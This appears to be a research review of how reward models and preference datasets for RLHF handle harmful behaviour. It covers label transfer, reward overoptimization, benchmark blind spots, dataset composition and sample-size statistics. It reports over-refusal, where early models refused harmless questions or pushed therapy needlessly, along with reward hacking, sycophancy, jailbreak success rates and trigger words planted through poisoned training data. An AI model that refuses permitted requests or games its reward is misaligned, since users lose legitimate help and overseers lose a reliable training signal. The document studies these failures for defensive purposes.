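A direct test of transfer would train a reward model on correctly labeled examples of some kinds of harm and measure its accuracy on the kinds left out. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, ran a variant of this test with the labels reversed. They took two strong open reward models, already trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred response gave plausible but harmful advice. All 1,000 pairs came from one domain, either medicine or finance. The test pairs, about 100 in each of eight domains, came from a different language model so that the reward models couldn't rely on the style of the training pairs.

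Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful response. Afterward, it did so in most pairs from the seven domains it had not been trained on, which included home repairs, legal problems and sports. The rate was 86.0 percent after training on medical pairs and 97.3 percent after training on financial pairs.

Such wide transfer suggests that the reward model represents harmful advice similarly across domains. Correct labels in one domain should then help in others, but this experiment can't measure how much, because the original model made no mistakes on the test. The effect weakened as the questions became less similar to those in training. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medical version preferred the harmful response in 17 percent of pairs and the financial version in 37 percent.

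Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the preferred one was more polite. After this training, the model preferred harmful advice 9.5 percent of the time overall, up from zero, and 22 percent of the time in medicine. The average lead of sound answers over harmful ones shrank from 37 points to 3. So a reward model can get worse at recognizing harm after further training on data with no harmful examples, and a developer who adds narrow preference data may need to keep some harmful examples in the training set.

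Tests of trained policies give more favorable evidence. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) trained policies with a reward model and a separate cost model, which scores harm, then tested them on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained policies substantially less harmful than the starting policy. However, training may have already covered many of the kinds of harm that HarmBench tests.

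### How learned judgments hold up under optimization

Most of these tests use fixed pairs, whereas policy training searches for responses with high scores. Measuring the effect of that search takes far more judgments than people can supply, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled pairs of responses from a policy, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

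They used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d).$$

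The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the proxy and the method ($\beta'$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta')$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta' - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

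More preference data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

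*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a simple formula for the effect of data. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies, built on Qwen3, have 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ increased from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fit much worse. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

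Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The gain over the original policy is then at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This suggests letting $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$, since further optimization would go beyond what the labels support. At $p = 1$, increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data's part of the limit by only about 24 percent. Collecting more ordinary pairs is therefore an expensive way to support stronger optimization.

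These experiments show how average quality changes, but they are weak tests for rare bad behavior. Aouad and colleagues selected from at most 8,192 responses per prompt, all from the reference policy, so a failure that occurs once in a million responses would hardly ever appear. Their normal distribution also makes disastrous responses extremely unlikely. In any setup with a gold model, a response that both the gold model and the proxy wrongly score highly counts as a success.

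Outside scores can also rise and then fall when the reward comes from a rubric instead of a reward model trained on preferences. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the outside score of a policy trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then declined while the rubric score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the outside score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

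### What benchmark scores measure and predict

The safety part of *RewardBench 2* has 450 prompts about harmful uses. Each comes with one response that refuses and three that comply, and the reward model has to score the refusal highest. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the best reward models score about 97 percent. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect whether a model also favors refusing harmless requests.

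The benchmark's safety test can also miss harmful advice. After training on reversed labels, Puri and Prakash's Llama-based reward models still scored 85.3 and 89.8 percent on this test, down from 96.3 percent. Their overall benchmark scores fell by only about 5 points and remained above that of the unmodified Qwen-based reward model. This is probably because the safety test compares refusal with compliance, while the harmful advice was a plausible answer to an innocent question. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* found that even a top-ranked reward model can score unnatural text above good answers.

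How well a benchmark score predicts results depends on how the developer uses the reward model. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate strongly with performance in best-of-$n$ sampling, where responses stay close to the original policy's. The scores correlate much less with the results of reinforcement learning, as an earlier section described. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after training.

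*R-Align* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is reward models that pick the right response for the wrong reason. It studies generative reward models, which explain their choices in writing, and uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare those explanations with reference explanations. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2*'s labels had a correlation of 0.38 with average performance after policy training. The correlation was 0.92 when a correct choice counted only if the reasons were also right.

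Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reward model on labels alone raised its accuracy on another benchmark from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of correct choices with faulty reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Such a model may do well on familiar pairs but fail when the superficial cue and the real reason favor different responses. The correlations come from only a few reward models, though, and the policy tests covered mathematics, science, code and general instructions, so they don't show whether sound reasons also predict safe behavior.

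### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy badly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training gets little signal about which ones to favor. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$, however accurate the reward model is.

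In the three-response example, a reward model that scores the good, mediocre and bad responses 0.01, 0 and −5 ranks every pair correctly. But its reward variance under the reference policy is about 0.0025, compared with 0.243 for the true rewards, which makes the minimum training time about 4.6 times as long. The earlier faulty reward model, which scores the bad response at 3, has a variance of 0.241. It would improve the policy much faster at first and then lead it to the bad response.

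Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one whose accuracy is at most $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. A reward model has accuracy $2/N$ if it correctly ranks one response above all the others and gets every other pair wrong. Training with such a model can still succeed if the top response is good and its reward is far enough above the rest. The theorem assumes a policy that treats every response separately, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same interplay between accuracy and reward variance. In some of these experiments, training on a proxy reward led to better results than training directly on the true reward.

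The same reward model can have high reward variance for one policy and low variance for another, which is another reason fixed benchmarks can't fully predict how training will go. Reward variance also can't replace coverage. In the example, changing the bad response's score from −5 to 3 barely changes the variance because the policy almost never gives that response.

### Small changes that reverse a ranking

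Even when labelers have compared examples of a behavior, the reward model may misjudge that behavior when it is worded differently. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a preference unstable if an edit that preserves the meaning reverses the reward model's ranking but not a person's. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model preferred a reply suggesting breathing exercises to one that welcomed the drinking, but lightly rewording both replies reversed its preference.

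Other reversals came from adding a warning to the better response and a reassuring phrase to the worse one. These are less convincing because a warning that an answer may be misleading gives the reader new information. The paper also examines trigger words planted through poisoned training data.

The rewording continued until the ranking flipped, so the examples show that such reversals exist but not how common they are in ordinary text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives a better idea of the frequency by training reward models on UltraFeedback and testing them on reWordBench, which alters the inputs of existing benchmarks. The best models of the two types it tested were 72.7 and 69.8 percent accurate. A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), includes three wordings of each request to test whether a reward model's choice stays the same.

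*Preference Instability* attributes the reversals to features that predict the labels in training but break under rewording. Its method reduces the errors by suppressing or correcting those features inside the reward model, without retraining on discovered failures. Preference data therefore needs more than one phrasing of a bad behavior to cover it. A reward model trained on a hundred similarly worded examples of encouragement to drink may still be unreliable on an example worded differently.

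## What bad behavior do existing preference datasets contain?

Public preference datasets contain many openly harmful answers, mostly to openly harmful requests. Pairs that compare such an answer with a good refusal are rarer than the datasets' size suggests, and the older datasets have few harmless requests that look dangerous. Labelers also mislabeled some bad behavior because they didn't recognize it.

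### The older public datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually a 52-billion-parameter one, and chose between two responses at every turn. On the helpfulness task, they chose the better response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a related collection whose organizers did not define "harmful" and encouraged people to pick topics within their own tolerance for risk.

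Researchers at Peking University then built three collections with more structured labels. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took opening questions from that red-team data and sampled answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often answered harmful requests. Labelers marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied similar labeling to responses from the model being trained. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write most of its prompts, asking them for questions that would break a given safety rule mildly, moderately or severely.

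| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | What produced the responses | Who labeled them | Pairs | Share involving harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Mostly 52B Anthropic models | Crowdworkers | About 162,000 | 27% of pairs come from red-teaming |
| BeaverTails | Red-teamers | Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers | 361,903 | 55% of safety labels are "unsafe" |
| Safe RLHF | Earlier safety datasets, then also researchers | The model in training | Crowdworkers | All pairs among 3 to 6 responses per prompt | 53% of the first model's test responses were harmful |
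| PKU-SafeRLHF | Language models (78%) | Small Alpaca models | People and GPT-4 | 166,800 | Prompts target 19 categories of harm |

About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-team comparisons in HH-RLHF use the earliest model, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The 22,000 comparisons from policies trained with reinforcement learning are all about helpfulness. So the dataset covers the harm that the earliest model produced, but little of the harm that the trained policies could still produce.

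The range of harms also depends on who wrote the prompts. At one point about 20 crowdworkers accounted for roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted the red-team prompts into ten groups, which included racist language, theft, pranks, violence and drugs. One group consisted of irrelevant prompts, and one crowdworker tried to provoke the model by asking what it would write in alphabet soup. The Peking University lists of 14 and 19 categories are more systematic, but neither has a category for flattering the user or for falsely claiming to have done work.

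### What each type of pair teaches

PKU-SafeRLHF includes a question about how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The first response explains how to use an intermediary, and the second warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Because only one response is safe, the label directly indicates whether the model should help. For another question, about how to steal classified data from a government, both responses recommend targeted phishing emails. A label on this pair can teach a reward model which response is less harmful, but not that a refusal would be better than either. Two safe responses, like the curt and kind refusals in the earlier bomb-making example, can only teach it what makes a good refusal.

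Some algebra shows why the last two types can't replace the first. For a harmful prompt, write the score as

$$r(x,y) = g\,h(y) + q(x,y),$$

where $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal, $q$ measures quality among responses of the same type, and $g$ is the gap between the types. If both responses in a pair are harmful, or both are refusals, then

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = q(x,y_w) - q(x,y_l).$$

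The gap $g$ cancels in such pairs, so even a million of them fit equally well with $g = -1$ and $g = +1$. At $\beta = 0.2$, $g = -1$ divides the odds of a harmful answer against a refusal with the same $q$ by about 148, and $g = +1$ multiplies them by about 148. The reward model can learn a badly wrong value of $g$, as the models trained only on helpfulness data did in the previous section.

Pairs that determine $g$ are a minority in two of the most popular datasets. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. The preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe in only 16 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs, or roughly 11,000 pairs in total. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2 percent of the preferred responses were unsafe. In HH-RLHF,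 87.2 percent of the rejected responses were safe, which is less surprising because most of that dataset is about helpfulness.

The PKU-SafeRLHF figure may be too high. In BeaverTails, which has similar responses, 45 percent of the labelers' safety labels were "safe". At that rate, at least one response in a pair would be safe about 69 percent of the time if the two were independent. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, and the newer prompts may be harder, which could explain some of the difference. But GPT-4o-mini may also have applied a stricter standard than the labelers did.

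Human reviewers found a similar problem in HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and her coauthors read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 43.7 percent were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. A reward model can correctly learn from this last group to prefer nonsense to harm, but developers would rather it learned to recognize a good refusal.

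### Labels on single responses

A label on each response can supply some of what the pairs lack. Dai and colleagues train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, on both rankings and safe-or-unsafe labels. For a response $y$ with cost $C(x,y)$, the extra term in the training objective is

$$\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(x,y)\big),$$

where $s(y)$ is $+1$ if the response is harmful and $-1$ if it is not. This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood for a comparison between $y$ and an imaginary response exactly on the border of safety, with a cost of zero. Every labeled response is therefore compared with a shared reference point, even if the dataset never pairs it with a response of the other type. Two phishing answers both get pushed above zero, while refusals elsewhere in the data get pushed below it. The reward model still has to generalize from those refusals to one about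 phishing, but the labels now give it a reason to do so.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that ranking two harmless responses by harm forces the cost model to give one a higher cost for no good reason. The safe labels reduce this problem because both costs can stay below zero, but their order may still be arbitrary.

Other developers have also moved toward labeling responses individually. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, but a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. *Suan* (2026) describes keeping the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and adding two flags to each pair to record whether each response is safe.

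Filtering prompts for reinforcement learning can also remove examples of bad behavior. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling eight responses to each harmful prompt and discarding the prompt if all eight are safe or all eight are unsafe, since identical outcomes provide no preference signal. This saves computation but removes the prompts on which the model fails most reliably. If the model complies with a harmful prompt 99 percent of the time, all eight responses will be unsafe, and the prompt discarded, about 92 percent of the time.

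### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Preference datasets also have gaps in their coverage of the opposite failure, over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. The comparisons in which a refusal loses have to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Lambert recalls that several models released in 2023 refused innocent questions because of single words such as "kill". He attributes this more to how developers balanced the data than to RLHF itself.

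HH-RLHF has few comparisons that would prevent needless refusal. *SEAL* (2024) finds that refusals make up 4.8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so a reward model has to learn from the prompt when refusal is right. The prompts differ greatly between the dataset's two parts. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the helpfulness part is full of words like "oregano" and "squash", while the harmlessness part is full of slurs and crime. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmlessness part. A model could lower its training error by treating such words as signs of danger, and their audit found that training on HH-RLHF can lead to different rates of needless refusal for different demographic groups.

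Bai and colleagues ran into over-refusal themselves. Some of their early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They explain that "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. What they wanted was a model that would explain the problem and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". But crowdworkers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data contained hardly any sophisticated replies to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. (The right share is a separate question, though *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) confirms that changing the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer trades safety against over-refusal.)

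Some newer datasets deliberately include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 synthetic prompts with responses. The prompts include direct harmful requests, elaborate jailbreaks, and harmless requests written to resemble both. But the paper's experiments use preference pairs built only from the harmful jailbreaks, so the pairs lack the contrast between harmful and harmless requests that the dataset was designed to provide.

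*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a version of WildJailbreak to measure how often models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One comparison model refused 99.6 percent of the harmful requests and answered 5.7 percent of the harmless ones. Another refused 12.6 percent of the harmful requests and answered 100 percent of the harmless ones.

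### What developers train on now

*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives one of the clearest recent descriptions of safety preference data. For harmful prompts, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For safe prompts, the preferred response answers the question and the rejected one refuses. Some of the unsafe responses and needless refusals come from prompt templates designed to produce them, and a moderation classifier filters the candidates. These pairs set the reward gap between answering and refusing on both kinds of prompt, which HH-RLHF does poorly. They provide less information about which of two safe responses is better. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this safety data alongside two sets of general human preferences.

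The supervised training data in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) include more than answers and plain refusals. Some responses point the user to a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer only the harmless part of a request. Preference pairs between these responses would teach something like Anthropic's "hostage negotiation", but the report describes the responses as examples to imitate.

Safety data can be a small share of an open general-purpose mixture. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces Olmo 3's recipe, in which WildJailbreak supplies 12,431 of about 150,000 preference pairs, or 8 percent. Other parts of the mixture can also counteract the safety data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) searched Dolci, the Olmo 3 training data, using features from inside a language model and found several samples that would teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. Safety benchmark results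 got worse after DPO. These samples are a plausible cause, but this comparison alone doesn't separate their effect from that of the rest of the data.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) provides 53,101 text-and-image queries, each with a preference pair. A large Qwen model labels the first pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, two reward models learn from those labels, and their scores determine the preferences in the dataset. Much other research still relies on the older datasets. *Suan* trains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and *CleanRM* (2026) uses PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels.

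### When the two responses come from different models

A pair can have one safe and one unsafe response and still teach the wrong lesson if something else also separates the two. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this with six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built preference pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in several ways, trained each model with DPO, and then gave it 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a jailbreaking test. These are the shares of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B:

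| Preferred response | Rejected response | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 43% |
| From the original labeled pair | From the original labeled pair | 27% | 58% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 43% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 74% |
| Human-chosen, from the dataset | The model's own | 64% | 87% |

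A separate reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first and third rows. In the last two rows, whether a response counted as preferred depended only on its source. GPT-4o's answers are presumably safer than a small model's, yet training on them as the preferred responses gave much worse results. The corresponding methods performed about equally well on general benchmarks.

When GPT-4o's answers made up one side of the pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated the preferred from the rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning superficial differences instead of safety. They tried to find the cue but could not. In a test with human-chosen responses, the attack success rate was 51 percent at baseline, 49 percent after matching the average length of the two sides, 60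 percent after removing formatting artifacts, and 53 percent after matching relevance.

The earlier algebra suggests an explanation. If every preferred response comes from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the policy, a reward model can fit all the labels by rewarding responses that sound like GPT-4o. The data contain no comparison between the policy's own refusals and its harmful answers, so the reward model could score either one higher. It could also score very well on held-out pairs, since those would contain the same cue.

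There is weaker evidence that using several models is itself the problem, as the paper's title suggests. When GPT-4o was the judge, a model's own responses did better than the pool of 11 models in all six cases, sometimes by only a few points, but by the keyword measure the pool did as well or better in all six. Pairing GPT-4o's responses with the model's own did worse than using only its own on both measures for five of the six models. Using many sources is probably much less harmful if each can supply both preferred and rejected responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes something close to this, with five open models generating both sides, though its special templates for bad responses could leave cues of their own.

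### Bad behavior that labelers don't recognize

Collecting more labels doesn't help if labelers prefer the bad response. Suppose 70 percent of them choose a persuasive falsehood over an honest "I don't know". The Bradley-Terry fit then converges to a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, in favor of the falsehood. The standard error is about 0.22 points with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000, so the extra labels only make the estimate of this gap more precise. At $\beta = 0.2$, training would multiply the odds of the falsehood by about 69.

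Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, an error they could have caught by trying the link. Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Agreement between the crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers averaged about 63 percent.

In another test, the reward model gave a false explanation of US presidential elections a much higher score than a response that said "I don't know". The explanation said a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes, but the real number is 270. Anthropic's researchers wrote the false answer, and they suspect it scored well partly because all the training responses were written by models. Poor coverage and poor labels can therefore produce the same mistake, and a developer who sees only the final score can't tell which one to fix.

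In BeaverTails, labelers agreed 81.7 percent of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9 percent on which of two answers was less harmful. If they erred independently and equally often in either direction, these rates would mean that a single label matches the majority view about 90 percent of the time for safety and 73 percent for the ranking. Averaging over more labelers would reduce independent errors, but not errors that labelers share, which raise agreement.

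AI labelers have the same limitation. PKU-SafeRLHF added GPT-4 because human labelers had been inconsistent even after extensive training, and it reports higher consistency, but a consistent labeler can still repeat the same mistake. *CleanRM*, which studies how to learn from noisy feedback, treats the severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF as clean labels, so its tests would count any mistakes in those levels as correct. A moderation classifier is even narrower, since it looks for certain kinds of unsafe content and may pass a flattering or subtly false answer as safe. *Anatomy of Post-Training* found examples in Dolci that would teach a model to answer physics questions sycophantically, which a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to catch.

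## How many bad examples are enough?

A few dozen well-chosen comparisons can be enough to teach a reward model that one known kind of failure is worse than an acceptable answer. Finding the failures is usually harder. The total effort depends on how rare they are, how many distinct kinds exist and whether anyone can describe them.

### Waiting for a rare failure to appear

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of responses, independently each time. The chance that $n$ responses contain no example is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

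$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 responses ($p = 0.00001$), a developer needs about 300,000 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Collecting 30 examples takes 3 million responses on average, and about 4 million for a 95 percent chance of getting all 30.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) applies the same formula to species that a sample misses. If 200 kinds of failure each occur in 1 of every 100,000 responses, a sample of 300,000 responses will miss about 10 of them. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing all 200, you need about 830,000 responses.

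These figures assume that failures are spread evenly over prompts, but most failures probably cluster on certain prompts. If a failure occurs in 1 percent of the responses to one prompt in a thousand, its overall frequency is 0.00001. A developer who knew which prompts to use would need only about 300 responses to see it.

Deliberate sampling goes further by producing the failure directly. Covering 200 known kinds of bad behavior with 30 pairs each takes 6,000 pairs. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.5 million pairs, 250 times as many, to supply the same examples. The comparison assumes that the generated failures resemble those that would emerge during training, and it covers only the kinds that someone can name.

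### Estimating what nobody has named

A developer can estimate how much a list of known failures leaves out. The method goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who was reporting on wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose red-teamers have collected $N$ failures and sorted them into kinds. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure belongs to an unseen kind is

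$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. To see why this works, remove one failure from the collection and ask whether it would have been new to the rest. It would have been new only if its kind appears once, so $N_1/N$ is the share of failures that would have come as a surprise.

If 50 of 1,000 failures are the only examples of their kind, the estimate is 5 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for the method:

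$$|M - \hat M| \le \frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$, where $M$ is the true unseen probability. At 95 percent confidence, this allows an error of 16 percentage points for 1,000 failures and 5 points for 10,000. The bound is a worst case, but it shows that a small red-teaming exercise can't establish that a list is nearly complete.

Even if it is correct to estimate that only 5 percent of failures are of unseen kinds, that may not be reassuring. If one response in 1,000 is a failure, one in 20,000 is a failure of an unseen kind. If the reward model mistakenly scored these failures two points above good answers, training with $\beta = 0.2$ would make them about as common as good answers.

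The estimate also depends on how failures are grouped into kinds. It is close to 100 percent if every wording counts as its own kind, because nearly all failures then appear only once, and it is zero if all harmful answers count as one kind. A useful definition would group failures that the reward model treats alike, so that labels on one affect the scores of the others.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends part of the theory from identical items to similar ones. Its method estimates the probability that a new item falls near one seen exactly $k$ times, for $k$ of at least 1. For $k$ up to half the sample size $n$, the worst-case mean squared error is of order $\sqrt{k}/n$, no worse in order than for identical items. A developer could use this to estimate how often new failures will resemble ones that red-teamers found only once. The method doesn't estimate the probability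 of failures unlike any in the collection, and the developer has to define similarity before looking at the data.

Good-Turing estimates apply only to the process that produced the sample. If red-teamers favor role-play, the failures they find don't show how often other tactics would succeed. Similarly, the reference policy's failures don't show which ones policy training will amplify.

### How many labels each kind needs

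Thirty pairs per kind is reasonable only if labelers can see a clear difference between the two responses. When the better response leads by one point, a Bradley-Terry labeler picks it 73 percent of the time, and the majority of 30 labels is wrong about 0.4 percent of the time. When it leads by half a point, the majority is wrong about 9 percent of the time. At that rate, a reward model that had to learn each kind from its own labels alone would misjudge about 18 of the 200 kinds.

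More kinds also mean more chances of an unlucky set of labels. Suppose each label is correct with probability $1/2 + \delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, all $K$ majorities are correct with probability at least $1-\eta$ if each kind has

$$m = \frac{\ln(K/\eta)}{2\delta^2}$$

labels. For a one-point lead and $\eta = 0.05$, this is about 78 labels per kind for 200 kinds and about 99 for 2,000. Ten times as many kinds need only 28 percent more labels each, though the total still rises almost 13-fold.

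Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, prove a result with the same logarithmic growth for DPO. They model a dataset as $K$ distinct values, such as risk aversion or openness. Each value has one cluster of examples that fit it and another of examples that go against it, with $Q$ examples in each cluster. After a limited amount of training, the share of new pairs that DPO's implicit reward gets wrong is at most

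$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

Im and Li calculate that ten values need more than 875 samples per value for near-zero error. For 200 values, keeping the error bound below 5 percent requires about 1,030 samples per value. The number of samples per value therefore rises by less than a fifth, while the total dataset grows about 23-fold.

The growth rate is more useful than the figure of 875. The formula gives an upper limit on error, so it shows how many samples are enough under the model, but fewer might do. The theorem also holds only with a certain probability, and the simplified version in Im and Li's main text guarantees that this probability is above zero only when $Q$ exceeds about 160,000. The proof covers one-token responses and new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply to failures that appear only after policy training.

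Experiments with 1 to 16 values supported the general pattern. When Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, reward margins grew more slowly the more values they included. In three language models, test error rose almost linearly with the number of values.

Their analysis also shows that, during training, one example changes another's reward margin in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' internal representations, provided the pairs share preferred or rejected responses, so examples with unrelated representations don't help each other. The theorem assumes that, apart from a shared component, the values lie in unrelated directions. If 200 named failures vary along only ten directions, they may need about as many labels as ten unrelated failures.

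### What obvious failures can teach

Labels reveal little about the size of a large score gap, which is why the factor $\kappa$ weakened the earlier bounds. Statisticians measure how much a label reveals with Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large sample can estimate a quantity. Liu and colleagues give the information from one Bradley-Terry comparison as

$$I = \sigma(\Delta)\big[1-\sigma(\Delta)\big]\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top},$$

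where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the responses' features. The first part, $\sigma(\Delta)[1-\sigma(\Delta)]$, is the information about the gap itself.

| True score gap | Labels that favor the better response | Information about the gap | Standard error with 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.56 |
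| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 2.2 |

About 38 comparisons at a gap of 5 provide as much information about the gap as one comparison at a gap of 0. The last standard error is only a rough guide, because all 30 labels have an 82 percent chance of agreeing. If they do, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and only regularization or stopping training early keeps the estimate finite. But 30 labels in agreement still show, at 95 percent confidence, that the gap exceeds about 2.25 points. A few obvious pairs can therefore settle the ranking without measuring the size of the gap.

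Blatantly bad examples are less useful for showing where acceptable answers end. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang et al., 2025) uses the example of acetaminophen, a common painkiller, and acetomorphine, another name for heroin. A comparison that prefers refusing to help with heroin over giving full instructions fits a rule against helping with heroin, but it also fits a rule against discussing any drug with a similar name. A near miss, such as a question about acetaminophen where the helpful answer beats a refusal, can separate the two rules.

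Near misses differ from near ties. Two identical responses have a reward gap of zero, but comparing them gives no information about feature weights because their features don't differ. If the reward depends on a single feature with a true weight of 1, comparing two responses with a gap of $\Delta$ gives $\Delta^2\sigma(\Delta)[1-\sigma(\Delta)]$ of information about that weight. This peaks at about 0.44 when the gap is 2.4 points and is still 0.17 when the gap is 5. Obvious failures are therefore much more useful for learning a feature's weight than for measuring the gap in a particular pair, provided the reward model has the right feature.

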